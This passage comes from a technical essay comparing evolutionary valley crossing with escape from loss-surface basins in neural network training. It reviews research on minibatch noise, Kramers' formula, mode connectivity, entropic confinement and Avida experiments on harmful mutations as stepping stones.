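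*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) proves a different limit. Its algorithm tries N random changes to the weights, measures the loss after each one on a minibatch, and keeps the best. As N goes to infinity and the steps become small, the chosen change on a smooth, sloping surface converges to the step that stochastic gradient descent would take on the same minibatch. Because both methods use the same data, this version does reproduce the correlations in minibatch noise. But the proof assumes the slope has a fixed size, so it doesn't settle the objection about step length.

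The number of random changes that must be tried to find one close to the gradient grows rapidly with the number of weights. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula by which a random change to three weights has a one in four chance of pointing within 60 degrees of the gradient. With 100 weights, the chance is about one in 20 million. They also treat the error from using a finite population as additional noise and compare it to neutral drift.

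Averaging many mutants works much better than keeping only the best. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) tests a method that perturbs a network 10,000 times and combines the perturbations, weighting each by its performance. On a network with 3.3 million weights, the resulting direction had a correlation of only 3.9 per cent with the true gradient on the same minibatch. After 2,000 steps, the network still classified 97.0 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.7 per cent for gradient-based training.

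Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the exact gradient until it had the same low correlation, which takes noise about 26 times as large as the gradient. The learning curve was almost identical to the evolution strategy's. So with small mutations, this kind of evolution behaves like noisy gradient descent. But the evolution strategy merges all the offspring into one new parent at every step, so no separate lineage survives.

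### Paying for depth or for length

Runtime analysis, a branch of computer science, measures how many trials a search algorithm needs. Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, applied it to the population that moves as one genotype. Their algorithm changes a string of n bits and accepts each change with probability

(1 − e^(−2βΔf))/(1 − e^(−2NβΔf)),

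where Δf is the change in fitness and β is the strength of selection. This is the earlier formula for the chance that a new mutation takes over a population of size N, which the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived. The algorithm sometimes accepts a harmful change and sometimes rejects a beneficial one.

In *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017) considered a valley that this algorithm has to cross by flipping one random bit at a time. The valley lies along a path on which neighboring points differ by one bit, and every point off the path has such low fitness that the search stays on it. Along the path, fitness falls from d₁ to 0 over ℓ₁ steps and then rises over ℓ₂ steps to a higher peak, d₂.

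For comparison, they used an algorithm that never accepts a loss of fitness but can flip several bits at once. It has to jump from the first peak to the nearest point on the far slope that is at least as fit. The distance is

ℓ* = ℓ₁ + d₁ℓ₂/d₂, rounded up,

and the average number of trials is proportional to n^ℓ*. With 10,000 bits, each additional step of distance makes the search 10,000 times as long.

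The algorithm that accepts losses can cross the valley one step at a time. On a slope where each step changes fitness by Δf, it is e^(−2(N−1)βΔf) times as likely to accept a step down as a step up. Over a descent of total depth d₁, these factors multiply to e^(−2(N−1)βd₁), regardless of the number of steps. The approximate numbers of trials below are for 10,000 bits, N = 6, β = 1, a far slope of four steps, and a second peak twice as high as the first.

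| Descent into the valley | Never accepts a loss | Accepts losses by Kimura's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, depth 1 | 10²⁴ | 10⁹ |
| 8 steps, depth 1 | 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 4 steps, depth 2 | 10²⁴ | 10¹³ |

For the search that accepts losses, doubling the length of the descent doubles the crossing time, while doubling the depth multiplies it by about 13,000. For the search that rejects losses, depth does not affect the crossing time as long as the second peak rises in proportion.

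Oliveto and colleagues prove the same dependence on depth for the Metropolis algorithm, which accepts every improvement and accepts a drop in fitness with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the drop. With very small moves, that algorithm behaves like downhill motion in the loss plus uniform noise, the process behind Kramers' formula. Both algorithms can also cross a series of valleys, and the time this takes depends on the depth and number of the valleys. Several shallow valleys in a row are therefore much easier to cross than one valley as deep as all of them combined, provided each peak is higher than the last.

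These results depend on a path across the valley that has no branches leading away from the goal. Paixão and colleagues studied a valley d bits wide in which most random changes near the goal lead away from it. Accepting losses still shortened the crossing time, but only by a factor exponential in d, which is modest compared with a time of about n^d when n is large. *Does Comma Selection Help to Cope with Local Optima?* examines an algorithm that can discard its best solution, on a standard test function with one local optimum. For all reasonable settings, being able to discard the best solution brings no appreciable speed-up.

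Too much noise also prevents a search from climbing. Near the top of a hill, nearly every random change is harmful, so the search must reject almost all. On a simple hill with 10,000 bits, Paixão and colleagues prove that the search is efficient when Nβ is at least about 5.8. If Nβ is below about 4.6 by a constant factor, the search time becomes exponential in a power of the number of bits. A high learning rate has a similar drawback in training.

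### The routes compared

The next table combines these results with the formulas from the preceding sections. The pairing of routes is an inference, because the formulas come from separate models.

| Route | Deeper valley | Wider valley, same depth | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape by uniform noise | exponentially slower | somewhat slower | exponentially faster |
| Sequential fixation | exponentially slower | somewhat slower | exponentially faster (smaller population) |
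| Stochastic tunneling through harmful intermediates | slower in proportion | about δ/μ times slower per extra mutation | slower (smaller population) |
| Several mutations at one birth | no effect | 1/μ times slower per extra mutation | slower (smaller population) |
| One long gradient step | no effect if it clears the crest | impossible if the step is too short | not needed |

Sequential fixation is the closest match to noise-driven escape. In both, the whole system has to pass through the worse state, and the wait grows exponentially with depth divided by noise. They differ in how long the system stays at the intermediate. In the earlier example, a population of 100 stays there for about 500,000 generations, until the second mutation arrives and spreads, while weights at the top of a crest soon slide down one side or the other.

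Width matters more in real training than the table suggests. Stretching a barrier to twice its width reduces its curvature to a quarter. If the noise is proportional to curvature, an exponent of 10 in the waiting time becomes 40, and the crossing is practically impossible. Genetic drift does not depend on the shape of the landscape in this way.

Several mutations at one birth resemble a long gradient step, because both can cross the valley without stopping in it. In the population of a million with μ = 10⁻⁶, a birth with both mutations occurs once in a million generations. One in 100 of these double mutants takes over, so the wait is 100 million generations. Tunneling takes a million generations, because a lineage of single mutants gets on average 100 chances, rather than one, to acquire the second mutation.

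The two kinds of jump reach different places, though. Mutation can produce any combination of changes, but the right one is rare and must then survive selection. A gradient step requires no waiting, but its direction comes from the local slope, so it cannot try arbitrary combinations of weights. It can overshoot a minimum along a steep direction, as the run in the pit did. A long step can reach a goal behind a barrier only if the goal lies roughly in line with the slope.

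Rare large jumps help in both settings. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) reviews results in which evolutionary algorithms leave local optima faster if they occasionally change many bits at once. The theory of heavy-tailed gradient noise predicts a similar effect in stochastic gradient descent.

### Why one set of weights cannot tunnel

Tunneling lowers a population's average fitness very little because very few individuals enter the valley. If 100 members of a population of a million have a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01, average fitness falls by only one part in a million. A training run has only one setting of the weights at a time, so its loss rises by the full amount when it enters a barrier.

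Using more computers does not change this. Large training runs spread each batch over many chips, but they average the gradients and apply them to one set of weights. This reduces the noise and makes crossing slower. Separate runs from different starting points give more chances of a crossing, but a run that crosses has no effect on the others. A closer equivalent to an evolving population would be a method that trains many networks side by side and replaces the worst with copies of the best.

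A large network might make up for this internally. Some of its units could start to form a new circuit, a group of weights that together perform one computation, while the rest keep producing the old answers. The half-built circuit would correspond to the rare lineage. We can infer how far this works from how gradients pass through a network.

Suppose a half-built circuit feeds into the network's output through a weight a, and its values have typical size 1 and are uncorrelated with the remaining error. Part of a parity function would behave like this. The circuit then raises the squared-error loss by a²/2, which is 0.5 when a = 1 but only 0.005 when a = 0.1. A weakly connected circuit can therefore exist while barely raising the loss, as a rare lineage can exist while barely lowering the population's mean fitness.

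The two kinds of crossing otherwise differ. The gradient shrinks a, because the circuit does only harm at this stage. The gradient on the weights inside the circuit is proportional to a, and so is the minibatch noise on them. When a reaches zero, the circuit stops changing, whereas a gene with no effect on fitness continues to mutate and drift. A lineage can also by luck grow to hundreds or thousands of members, each with its own chance of the next mutation, but a half-built circuit doesn't reproduce, so it stays a single copy. Random starting weights give a network many different circuit fragments, and training can strengthen the useful ones, but this supply is largely fixed at the start.

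Spare circuits can also open a path around the barrier. If a is zero, the weights inside the circuit can take any values without raising the loss, and once the circuit is complete, increasing a lowers the loss. But the middle of this path is perfectly flat, with neither a slope nor noise to move the weights along it. Extra capacity therefore replaces the valley with a plateau, which training may still fail to cross.

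### Drift or fluctuating selection

Minibatch noise resembles genetic drift because both come from random sampling and weaken in the same way as the sample grows. Batch size can therefore take the place of population size in the formulas.

The mechanisms differ, however. Drift affects every gene, including those with no effect on fitness. Minibatch noise arises because the loss surface changes with each sample of data, favoring somewhat different weights. The noise therefore acts only on weights that affect the loss on at least some examples, and it disappears when every example is fitted perfectly. Fluctuating selection, in which changing conditions favor different genotypes at different times, has the same properties. It does not act on a gene that makes no difference in any season, and it causes genes that matter in the same season to rise and fall in frequency together.

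The two kinds of noise also lead to different crossing laws. Suppose a mutation's fitness disadvantage averages 0.01 but varies randomly between generations with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a population so large that drift is negligible, the logarithm of the ratio of mutants to the original type follows a random walk. While the mutants are rare, the chance that this ratio ever grows by a factor M is roughly M^−2, or about one in a million for thousandfold growth. This chance does not depend on the population size N, whereas the chance of spreading by drift falls exponentially as N increases.

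Gess and Heydecker's power law for loss spikes has the same form, which supports the comparison with fluctuating selection, although their model has no barriers. Minibatch noise is thus best described as fluctuating selection whose strength depends on sample size, as the strength of drift does. The formulas for drift are still a useful approximation where the noise is roughly uniform, but they don't account for how it tends to vanish at low loss.

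### Flat minima and survival of the flattest

Minibatch noise and large steps often leave training in flat minima, and evolution can favor flatness too. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues described "survival of the flattest" in experiments with self-copying computer programs. At high mutation rates, programs that copied themselves slowly but tolerated mutations could displace faster programs that mutations easily damaged.

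A high mutation rate can favour a genotype with lower fitness if fewer of its mutations are lethal. Suppose one genotype has fitness 1.1 and 80 per cent of its mutations are lethal, while another has fitness 1 and 20 per cent of its mutations are lethal. With an average of 0.1 mutations per offspring, the first multiplies by 1.015 per generation after losses and the second by 0.980, so the first wins. With an average of 0.5, the factors are 0.74 and 0.90, so the second wins.

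The raised bowl in the earlier example gives a similar result for training. Its minimum has a higher loss than the narrow pit's, but noise proportional to curvature keeps the run in the bowl nearly all the time. In both cases, random displacements do more damage in a sharp region than in a flat one, so the flat region can be favored even when the sharp one contains the best single point.

The processes that lead to this outcome differ. Survival of the flattest is a competition between genotypes that exist at the same time, and fitness still matters. If the sharp genotype had fitness 2, it would win even at the higher mutation rate. A single training run has no competitor and ends up in a flat minimum because it leaves sharp ones sooner, or because its learning rate makes them unstable, however low their loss.

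The evolution strategy that Zhang and colleagues studied is a closer equivalent. It judges a parent by the average performance of many perturbed copies. If the perturbations have variance σ² in each weight, the average loss of the copies is approximately

loss of the parent + ½σ² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions),

so sharpness counts as an extra cost. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the method tends to seek out robust regions. The oscillation in Cohen and colleagues' central flow adds a term of the same form, with the curvature of the sharpest direction in place of the sum.

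Flatness matters even when mutations are too rare for genotypes to compete in this way, because a broad plateau contains more genotypes than a narrow peak. Suppose a single genotype has fitness 1.01 and a plateau of 1,000 genotypes has fitness 1. With ν = 500, the population spends 1/145 as much time at each plateau genotype as at the peak, but 87 per cent of its time on the plateau as a whole. With ν = 1,000, it spends 95 per cent of its time at the peak. Sella and Hirsh call the quantity that balances selection against drift "free fitness", after free energy in physics. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* describes the two extremes of this distribution, in which all genotypes are equally likely when ν is zero and the population stays near maximum fitness when ν is very large.

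Kucharavy and colleagues argue from the evolutionary side that flatness has more to do with redundancy than with good performance on unseen data. A network in which several parts detect the same feature can lose one of those parts without much harm, so its loss surface is flat. On that view, noise would steer training toward redundant networks, whether or not they compute what their designers wanted.

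## Experiments on networks: how often training changes basin

Minibatch noise can carry a network out of a trap, and in one deliberately constructed case the waiting times followed the exponential law in Kramers' formula. There is little evidence of such crossings in ordinary training. Networks that start from the same weights can end in different basins, but they usually diverge very early, before a barrier has formed between them. Later in training, noise tends to keep a network in its current basin.

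### A network trapped on purpose

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner built a 170-weight network with a trap whose barrier they could calculate. The network had three layers and no nonlinear units, so it could only multiply its inputs by a matrix. That matrix was the product of three others, one for each layer, and this was enough to give the loss surface several minima. The data contained two patterns, or features, of nearly equal strength. The loss was the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights.

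The penalty creates the trap. If a feature's ideal strength is a and the network currently represents it with strength λ, that feature contributes

½(λ − a)² + (3β/2) × λ^(2/3)

to the loss, where β sets the size of the penalty. When λ is close to zero, a small increase adds much more to the penalty than it takes off the error. The loss therefore climbs at first, and for moderate β it then dips into a second minimum, where the network has learned the feature. If β is too large, the second minimum disappears.

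Ersoy and Wiesner first trained the network at β = 0.361, where it could keep only the stronger feature, and then continued at β = 0.32, where it could keep both. Starting from random weights at β = 0.32, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). Starting from the weights trained at β = 0.361, it stayed trapped with one feature for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. They made a deeper trap by raising β until the network kept neither feature. From there it took more than 7,000 epochs to learn one feature and more than 10,000 to learn both.

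They also measured the escape time at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, averaging 50 runs at each. Kramers' formula predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. A straight line fitted the five averages with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit). The batch size stayed at 64 throughout, so the measurements don't show whether doubling the batch size has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

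In another version, the network trained on only 25 examples. Its error on unseen data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, as in grokking. But the batch size was 64, larger than the training set, so each step would normally use all the data and have no minibatch noise. The delay may have been slow movement across a plateau instead of a wait for noise to push the network over a barrier.

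### Why the measured barrier was so high

The slope of the fitted line gives a barrier of 0.15, with an uncertainty of 0.05, whereas Ersoy and Wiesner put the climb along the lowest path at 0.003. They attribute the difference to the shape of the loss surface in the other 169 directions, but shape multiplies the wait by the same factor at every temperature. On a plot of log waiting time against inverse temperature, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so shape cannot account for the figure of 0.15. The effect would also be in the wrong direction, because Ersoy and Wiesner describe the saddle as broader than the trap, and in Kramers' theory a broad saddle shortens the wait.

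The smaller number may be too low, which would explain part of the gap. With β = 0.32 and a = 0.8, the loss formula has a peak near λ = 0.09 and gives a barrier of about 0.028, which would make the gap fivefold instead of fiftyfold. The same formula gives the minimum with both features a loss about 0.02 higher than the trap's, although Ersoy and Wiesner call it the global minimum. By these figures, the network escaped to a solution with a smaller prediction error but a higher total loss.

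The rest of the gap may come from how Ersoy and Wiesner estimated the temperature. They used the total variance of the gradients over all the weights, but the noise acting on the missing feature is much weaker than average. The strength of a feature is the product of three factors, one from each layer, and the gradient on each factor is proportional to the product of the other two. When all three are near zero, the gradients and their noise almost vanish.

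*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast the noise fades. In a three-layer network, the variance of the noise along a feature of strength λ is roughly proportional to λ^(8/3), and the response to the slope is proportional to λ^(4/3). The effective temperature therefore falls as λ^(4/3), so a feature at a tenth of its original strength has about a twentieth of the temperature. An estimate that misses this drop would put the barrier many times too high. This explanation is an inference, because the derivation has no weight penalty and assumes that the layers stay balanced.

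The vanishing noise also makes the escape puzzling, because there is no noise along the second feature when it is completely absent. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that minibatch noise in deep linear networks does not allow jumps from lower to higher rank, which here means from fewer features to more. Ersoy and Wiesner observed such jumps, perhaps because the saved weights retained a small remnant of the second feature. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the exponential dependence on learning rate than for any particular barrier height or explanation of how the escape began.

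### Searching ordinary runs for crossings

Two studies from 2018 found little evidence that networks encounter such traps in ordinary training. Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, compared image networks with glasses, materials whose atoms get stuck in poor arrangements as they cool. They measured how far the weights moved over different stretches of training. In a simulated glass, movement stalls for long periods because the system is caught in a local minimum. The networks showed no such stall, and their loss fell almost to zero, whereas a glass with as many moving parts would need an exponentially long time to reach its lowest energy.

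Training did slow down, but Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute this to a growing number of flat directions. One of their networks had a single, very wide hidden layer, which theory suggests has no barriers, and it slowed down in the same way. When they cut that network to 10 hidden units, the loss levelled off well above zero and the weights stalled as in a glass. Barriers may therefore trap networks that are too small for their task. The evidence is indirect, because measuring how far weights move does not identify the basin they are in.

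In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) calculated the loss on the full training set at 10 points between the old and new weights of each update. They counted a barrier as crossed if any of these points had a higher loss than both ends. The table gives the number of crossings in an epoch of 450 steps.

| Network | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
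| ResNet-56 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Small fully connected network | 0 | 3 | 5 | not trained that long |

Even in the epoch with the most crossings, about 95 per cent of steps crossed no barrier. In VGG-11, the barriers were much lower than the loss at the time. A typical step went from one wall of a valley to the other, with lower loss in between. Halving the learning rate in VGG-11 reduced the average height of the loss above its lowest point between the walls from 0.063 to 0.010 in the first epoch.

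The lowest points went up and down from step to step, so a run that stayed close to the valley floor might meet barriers that a bouncing run passes above. Xing and colleagues expected runs with small learning rates to cross these barriers, but they didn't. They suggest that such runs go around the barriers in another direction.

This method would detect a single long step over a crest, like the jump out of the pit in the first section. It would miss the slow escape that Kramers described, in which many small pushes add up. Each step of that climb goes from a lower loss to a higher one, and the loss along the way need not rise above the loss at both ends.

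Xing and colleagues also trained networks on the full data, replacing minibatch noise with noise added at every step. This noise was equally strong in every direction, which is the simplest assumption in escape theory. The networks got stuck at a higher loss, and their weights grew to more than four times their usual overall size. Lowering the learning rate or removing the noise did not free them, but switching to ordinary minibatches did. Results for uniform noise are therefore a poor guide to the effects of minibatch noise in these networks.

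### Splitting one run into two

Another way to study the choice of basin is to copy a partly trained network and see whether the copies end up in the same basin. Frankle and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2020. They trained each copy on the same data in a different order, then measured the loss along the straight line between two trained copies. If there is no barrier on this line, the two networks have linear mode connectivity.

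Copies of a network made at the start of training ended up with a high barrier on the straight line between them. Copies made after a small fraction of training had no such barrier, although different minibatch noise still led them to different weights. If noise often carried networks into new basins late in training, copies made late should have ended up in separate basins too.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) asked whether the early separation needs random noise. They changed the weights of one copy of a network, then trained it and an unchanged copy on the same batches in the same order. Their main test used ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At the start of training, changing a single weight produced a large barrier between the finished networks. When they made the same changes after only 0.5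 per cent of training, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still led to a barrier.

Two early copies can therefore end up in different places without random pushes, because training itself amplifies tiny differences between them. Kwok and colleagues found almost no barrier between the copies just after the change, but the barrier grew during training. So both copies can go downhill all the way, without climbing over the barrier that later separates them.

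A barrier on the straight line between two networks can be misleading because reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes. Two networks that differ only in this order can have a high barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would bring each pair closer together, but this did not lower the barriers. They conclude that the copies probably differ in what they compute, though they can't rule out that a better search would find a reordering that lowers the barriers.

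Larger batches and a longer warmup made training less sensitive to the changes, while Adam made it more sensitive. A wider, shallower network was the most stable design, but even with a longer warmup it remained sensitive at the very start of training.

Language models can become less stable with more training. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT from three stages of pre-training and trained them further on five tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pre-training, 2 million steps, produced the highest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they trained OLMo, a model that generates text, on mathematics problems. Further training can therefore still send runs from an extensively trained network into different basins, and results from small image networks may not carry over to language models.

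### Low-loss paths and entropic confinement

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found curved paths of low loss that connect two separately trained networks and go around the barrier on the straight line between them. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab argue that training doesn't wander along these paths because they get narrower away from their ends and noise pushes the weights back out of the narrow parts.

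Their derivation starts with a valley whose floor is perfectly level. Let y be the position along the floor and x the distance up the walls, and let the loss be

½g(y) × x²,

where g(y) is the curvature of the walls. On the floor itself, x is zero and so is the loss, whatever the value of y. There is no barrier along the floor, and without noise the weights would stay wherever they were put.

Noise keeps knocking the weights up the walls. If it has the same strength everywhere, with temperature T, and the weights move across the valley much faster than along it, x has a variance of T/g(y) at each position. The slope along the valley is half the rate of change of g, multiplied by x². Its average is therefore

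½T × (rate of change of g)/g,

which is the slope of an effective loss of ½T ln g(y). The weights drift along the floor as though narrow places were higher than wide ones. (Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which changes the size of the effect but not its direction.)

They call this an entropic force, because it comes from the room available for random movement and disappears when the noise does. A force that is weak in each direction can add up to a very strong one across many. If the curvature of the walls rises fourfold in one direction, the effective loss rises by 0.69 times the temperature. If it rises fourfold in 100 directions at once, the effective loss rises by 69 times the temperature, even though the true loss along the floor has not changed.

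To see whether real networks have valleys like this, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several copies of an image network on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. They then connected each pair with a chain of intermediate networks, linked as if by springs, and moved the chain sideways down the loss slope until the loss along it was low. The loss on these paths was often lower than at the ends. However, the curvature rose steeply toward the middle, both in the sharpest direction and summed over all directions. It kept rising even where the loss was constant, so changes in loss did not cause the rise.

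They then placed networks partway along one of the paths and resumed training. Ordinary training soon moved the weights off the path, so after every 15 steps they returned the weights to the nearest point on it. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, and those that started farther from it took longer. The loss rose over the last stretch, but the networks still reached the end, which shows that noise can push the weights more strongly than the slope of the loss does.

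More noise, from either smaller batches or higher learning rates, made the networks return faster. The effect of the learning rate remained when time was measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so longer steps alone did not explain it. Adam and a form of momentum also returned the networks faster than plain stochastic gradient descent did.

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the splitting experiment and measured both loss and curvature along the straight lines between the copies. For early splits, the loss varied more along the line than the curvature did. For later splits, the loss barrier had almost gone, but the curvature still had a bump. They found the same pattern in a larger network trained on a 100-class image dataset. They interpret this to mean that loss barriers separate runs early in training and that narrow passages help confine them later.

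The main limitation is the choice of paths. Many low-loss paths join any two networks, and the search method may tend to find narrow ones, though the straight lines between the copies also had the bump in curvature. Keeping the networks on a path makes the push measurable but prevents them from taking any wider route nearby. The experiments show that noise opposes movement along these paths, but they do not measure how often an unconstrained run would get from one end to the other.

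### Training on data that never repeat

The experiments so far repeated small datasets many times during training, whereas large language models train on most of their data only once or a few times. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether minibatch noise has the same effect in both cases. They trained image networks and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, with different batch sizes and compared them after equal numbers of steps.

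When the data repeated, large-batch runs improved faster at first but levelled off at a higher loss on unseen data. Vyas and colleagues suggest that small batches supplied enough noise to escape poor minima. When the data did not repeat, this advantage disappeared, and larger batches gave a lower loss throughout. The only remaining benefit of small batches was that each step took less computation.

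Vyas and colleagues considered two explanations for the better results with large batches. Strong noise might send training to a different and worse region, or it might only shake the weights around the route that noiseless training would take, which they call the golden path hypothesis. To test this, they started runs with small batches and later increased the batch size. In GPT-2-small, they raised it from 64 to 512 after 60 per cent of training. The loss dropped quickly and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a run that had used large batches throughout. This fits the golden path hypothesis, because a run that the noise had sent to a worse region should have stayed worse.

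They also compared the networks' predictions, and by this measure the earlier noise had no lasting effect. After the switch to larger batches, a network's predictions differed from those of a low-noise network at the same loss about as much as the predictions of two low-noise networks with different random starting weights differ from each other.

The golden path hypothesis is about the loss and the network's outputs. Vyas and colleagues say that its simple form fails for the weights, partly because hidden units can be reordered. Noise could therefore still have moved training to a different basin, as long as that basin gave similar predictions. The comparison averages over test examples, so it could also miss a difference that appears only on rare inputs. The experiments varied the batch size but kept the learning rate fixed, so they did not test whether large steps have lasting effects.

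When training repeats data, the difference in results between small and large batches is better established than the conclusion that small batches help networks escape. Vyas and colleagues compared where the runs ended, and those endpoints could also differ because noise made the networks more likely to take a different path early in training.

### Changing the learning rate during a run

The learning rate can affect what a network learns by changing the order in which it learns patterns, which does not require the network to move from one basin to another. In 2019, Li, Wei and Ma added to images a small patch that a network could use to identify the class. Networks that started with a low learning rate memorized the patch at once and then did worse on unmodified images than networks that started with a high rate, which did not learn the patch until the rate dropped.

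Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, intervened later, when training reached the edge of stability. They trained a small network on 10,000 images to distinguish cars from trucks, using all the data at every step so there was no minibatch noise. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness threshold was 200. When the sharpness reached it, they copied the network and halved the copy's learning rate, which raised its threshold to 400. The original stayed at the edge while the copy left it for a time.

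Kwag and colleagues tracked four groups of 50 images each: typical images, ambiguous images, typical images with the wrong label, and images altered to lie far from the rest of their class. The network at the edge of stability made faster progress on the altered and mislabeled images, while the copy with the lower learning rate was faster on the typical and ambiguous ones. The researchers compared the two networks at equal values of steps multiplied by learning rate, so the difference was not simply due to one network training faster.

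They explain the advantage by self-stabilization, in which the correction that limits the sharpness also changes the loss on individual images. A group benefits if its gradients line up with the sharpest direction and do not die out. To test the first condition, they altered the images by the same distance but in random directions, so that the gradients no longer lined up. The advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the altered images faded as the network became confident about them, and only the mislabeled images still benefited.

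The effect appeared in other networks and with other pairs of classes, but weakened as the number of classes grew. It was also weaker when the learning rate dropped long after training had reached the edge. Kwag and colleagues did not test whether the two copies ended in different basins. According to the central-flow theory, the limit on sharpness can change a network's route within a single valley, which would be enough to explain the results.

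### Agreement and conflict with escape theory

Kramers' theory already includes the entropic confinement that Di Carlo and colleagues describe, as the effect that makes a narrow saddle hard to find.

More noise speeds up movement in either direction, so it can both shorten the wait to cross a barrier, as in Kramers' formula, and return a network to the end of its path sooner, as Di Carlo and colleagues found. For a barrier in the loss, a higher temperature also improves the odds of reaching the top. An entropic barrier under uniform noise grows in proportion to the temperature, which cancels this benefit and leaves the odds unchanged. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch would then help a network get through the narrow middle of a level path only by making each attempt faster.

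Crossing along the valley floor is less likely when the noise is proportional to curvature. The walls get sharper toward the middle, so the noise across the valley gets stronger there, which increases the push back toward the ends. There is also almost no noise along the level floor, so under the theory of Xie and colleagues, escape is more likely to happen across saddles in sharp directions. The late-split experiments suggest that such escapes are rare too, at least in these networks and over runs of ordinary length.

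The splitting experiments conflict more clearly with escape theory on timing. Escape theory describes weights that settle in a basin, stay for a long time and eventually leave. In the experiments, the outcome is least determined at the start, before the weights have settled anywhere. The model of Yang and colleagues, in which a valley forks and the branches later become hard to leave, fits these results better. It also agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that larger batches make the outcome less sensitive to small changes. But a change to one weight can also determine which branch the weights enter, so noise is not the only possible cause.

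If crossings are rare, barriers must seldom block large networks from reaching a low loss, because these networks reach one anyway. Furman and colleagues argue from theory that training does not depend on a large, unlikely fluctuation where every poor region has a way out along which the loss never rises. The very small network that Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained shows that this isn't guaranteed. Even when a network reaches a low loss, other solutions with a low loss may be out of reach. In these experiments, a network could easily take either branch of a fork at the start of training, but once it had settled in one, minibatch noise seldom moved it to the other.

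## Experiments and genome studies: how often populations cross valleys

The most direct observations of valley crossing come from self-copying computer programs, because researchers can inspect every ancestor and rerun history without the harmful step. Crossings were rare in these experiments, but a few led to very large gains. The evidence from living organisms is less direct. A yeast experiment found a valley but no crossing, and estimates for mitochondrial genes depend on models. Measurements of large fitness landscapes suggest that populations can often reach high fitness without crossing a valley.

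### Digital evolution without harmful mutations

Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, used Avida, a simulated world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. A program gains fitness by copying itself in fewer processor cycles or by performing any of nine logical operations, which earn it extra processor time. The hardest operation, EQU, checks bit by bit whether two numbers match.

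In the experiments described in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010), each population had up to 10,000 programs of 50 instructions and evolved for about 45,000 generations. A quarter of births introduced a mutation, which changed one instruction. No birth could introduce two, so a lineage could not jump over a valley in a single generation.

In the control treatment, mutations entered the population as they arose. In the other treatments, the software tested each newborn program and blocked harmful mutations. In one, it undid them, which reduced the total supply of mutations. In another, it drew new mutations until it found a permitted one, which increased the number of lethal mutations. In a third, it replaced lethal mutations as well, and in two more it blocked only mutations that lowered fitness by more than 1 per cent.

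With 50 populations per treatment, the control populations ended significantly fitter than those in each of the five other treatments. Those five had different side effects but did not differ significantly from one another in fitness, so the side effects probably don't explain the controls' advantage. Each of the five also had at least one population that matched the fittest controls, so populations could reach high fitness without harmful steps, but they were less likely to do so in the time available.

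Covert found the crossings by tracing the ancestry of the most common program at the end of each control run. For every ancestor with a harmful mutation, he built a copy without that mutation. If the copy was less fit than the ancestor, and the ancestor was fitter than the lineage had been before the mutation, the mutation had become useful in combination with a later one. This test excludes harmful mutations that merely spread alongside a beneficial one.

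| Mutations in the 50 control lineages | Number |
|---|---|
| All mutations | 22,263 |
| Harmful when they arose | 1,746 |
| Lowered fitness by more than 1 per cent | 626 |
| Of these, later became useful in combination | 106 |
| Still present and useful at the end | 36 |

A harmful mutation may later prove useful without having been necessary, so Covert restarted evolution from each of the 36 mutants and from its immediate parent, with 20 populations for each and no further harmful mutations allowed. After about 3,600 generations, the populations started from the mutant were significantly fitter than those started from the parent in 11 of the 36 cases. In six of the 11, their median fitness was at least ten times higher. The other 25 cases showed no significant difference.

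The 36 mutations amount to one lasting crossing per population every 62,500 generations, and the 11 amount to one every 205,000. In the replays, the parents did significantly worse over 3,600 generations without the 11 mutations. Covert later described the 11 as necessary for the populations' continued evolution, which is a slightly stronger claim than the replays support.

### One crossing in detail

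In one of the 36 cases, a mutation undid a recent improvement in copying speed. The program now needed 282 processor cycles to copy itself instead of 251, which lowered its fitness by 9 per cent. A neutral mutation followed, and then one that enabled the program to perform EQU and raised its fitness eightfold. Without the first mutation, the last one would have lowered fitness by 99 per cent.

Only 29 programs ever had either of the two intermediate genotypes, although the population held up to 10,000. This is stochastic tunneling, and the numbers fit the theory that a lineage with a 9 per cent disadvantage seldom grows much beyond 11 members at a time.

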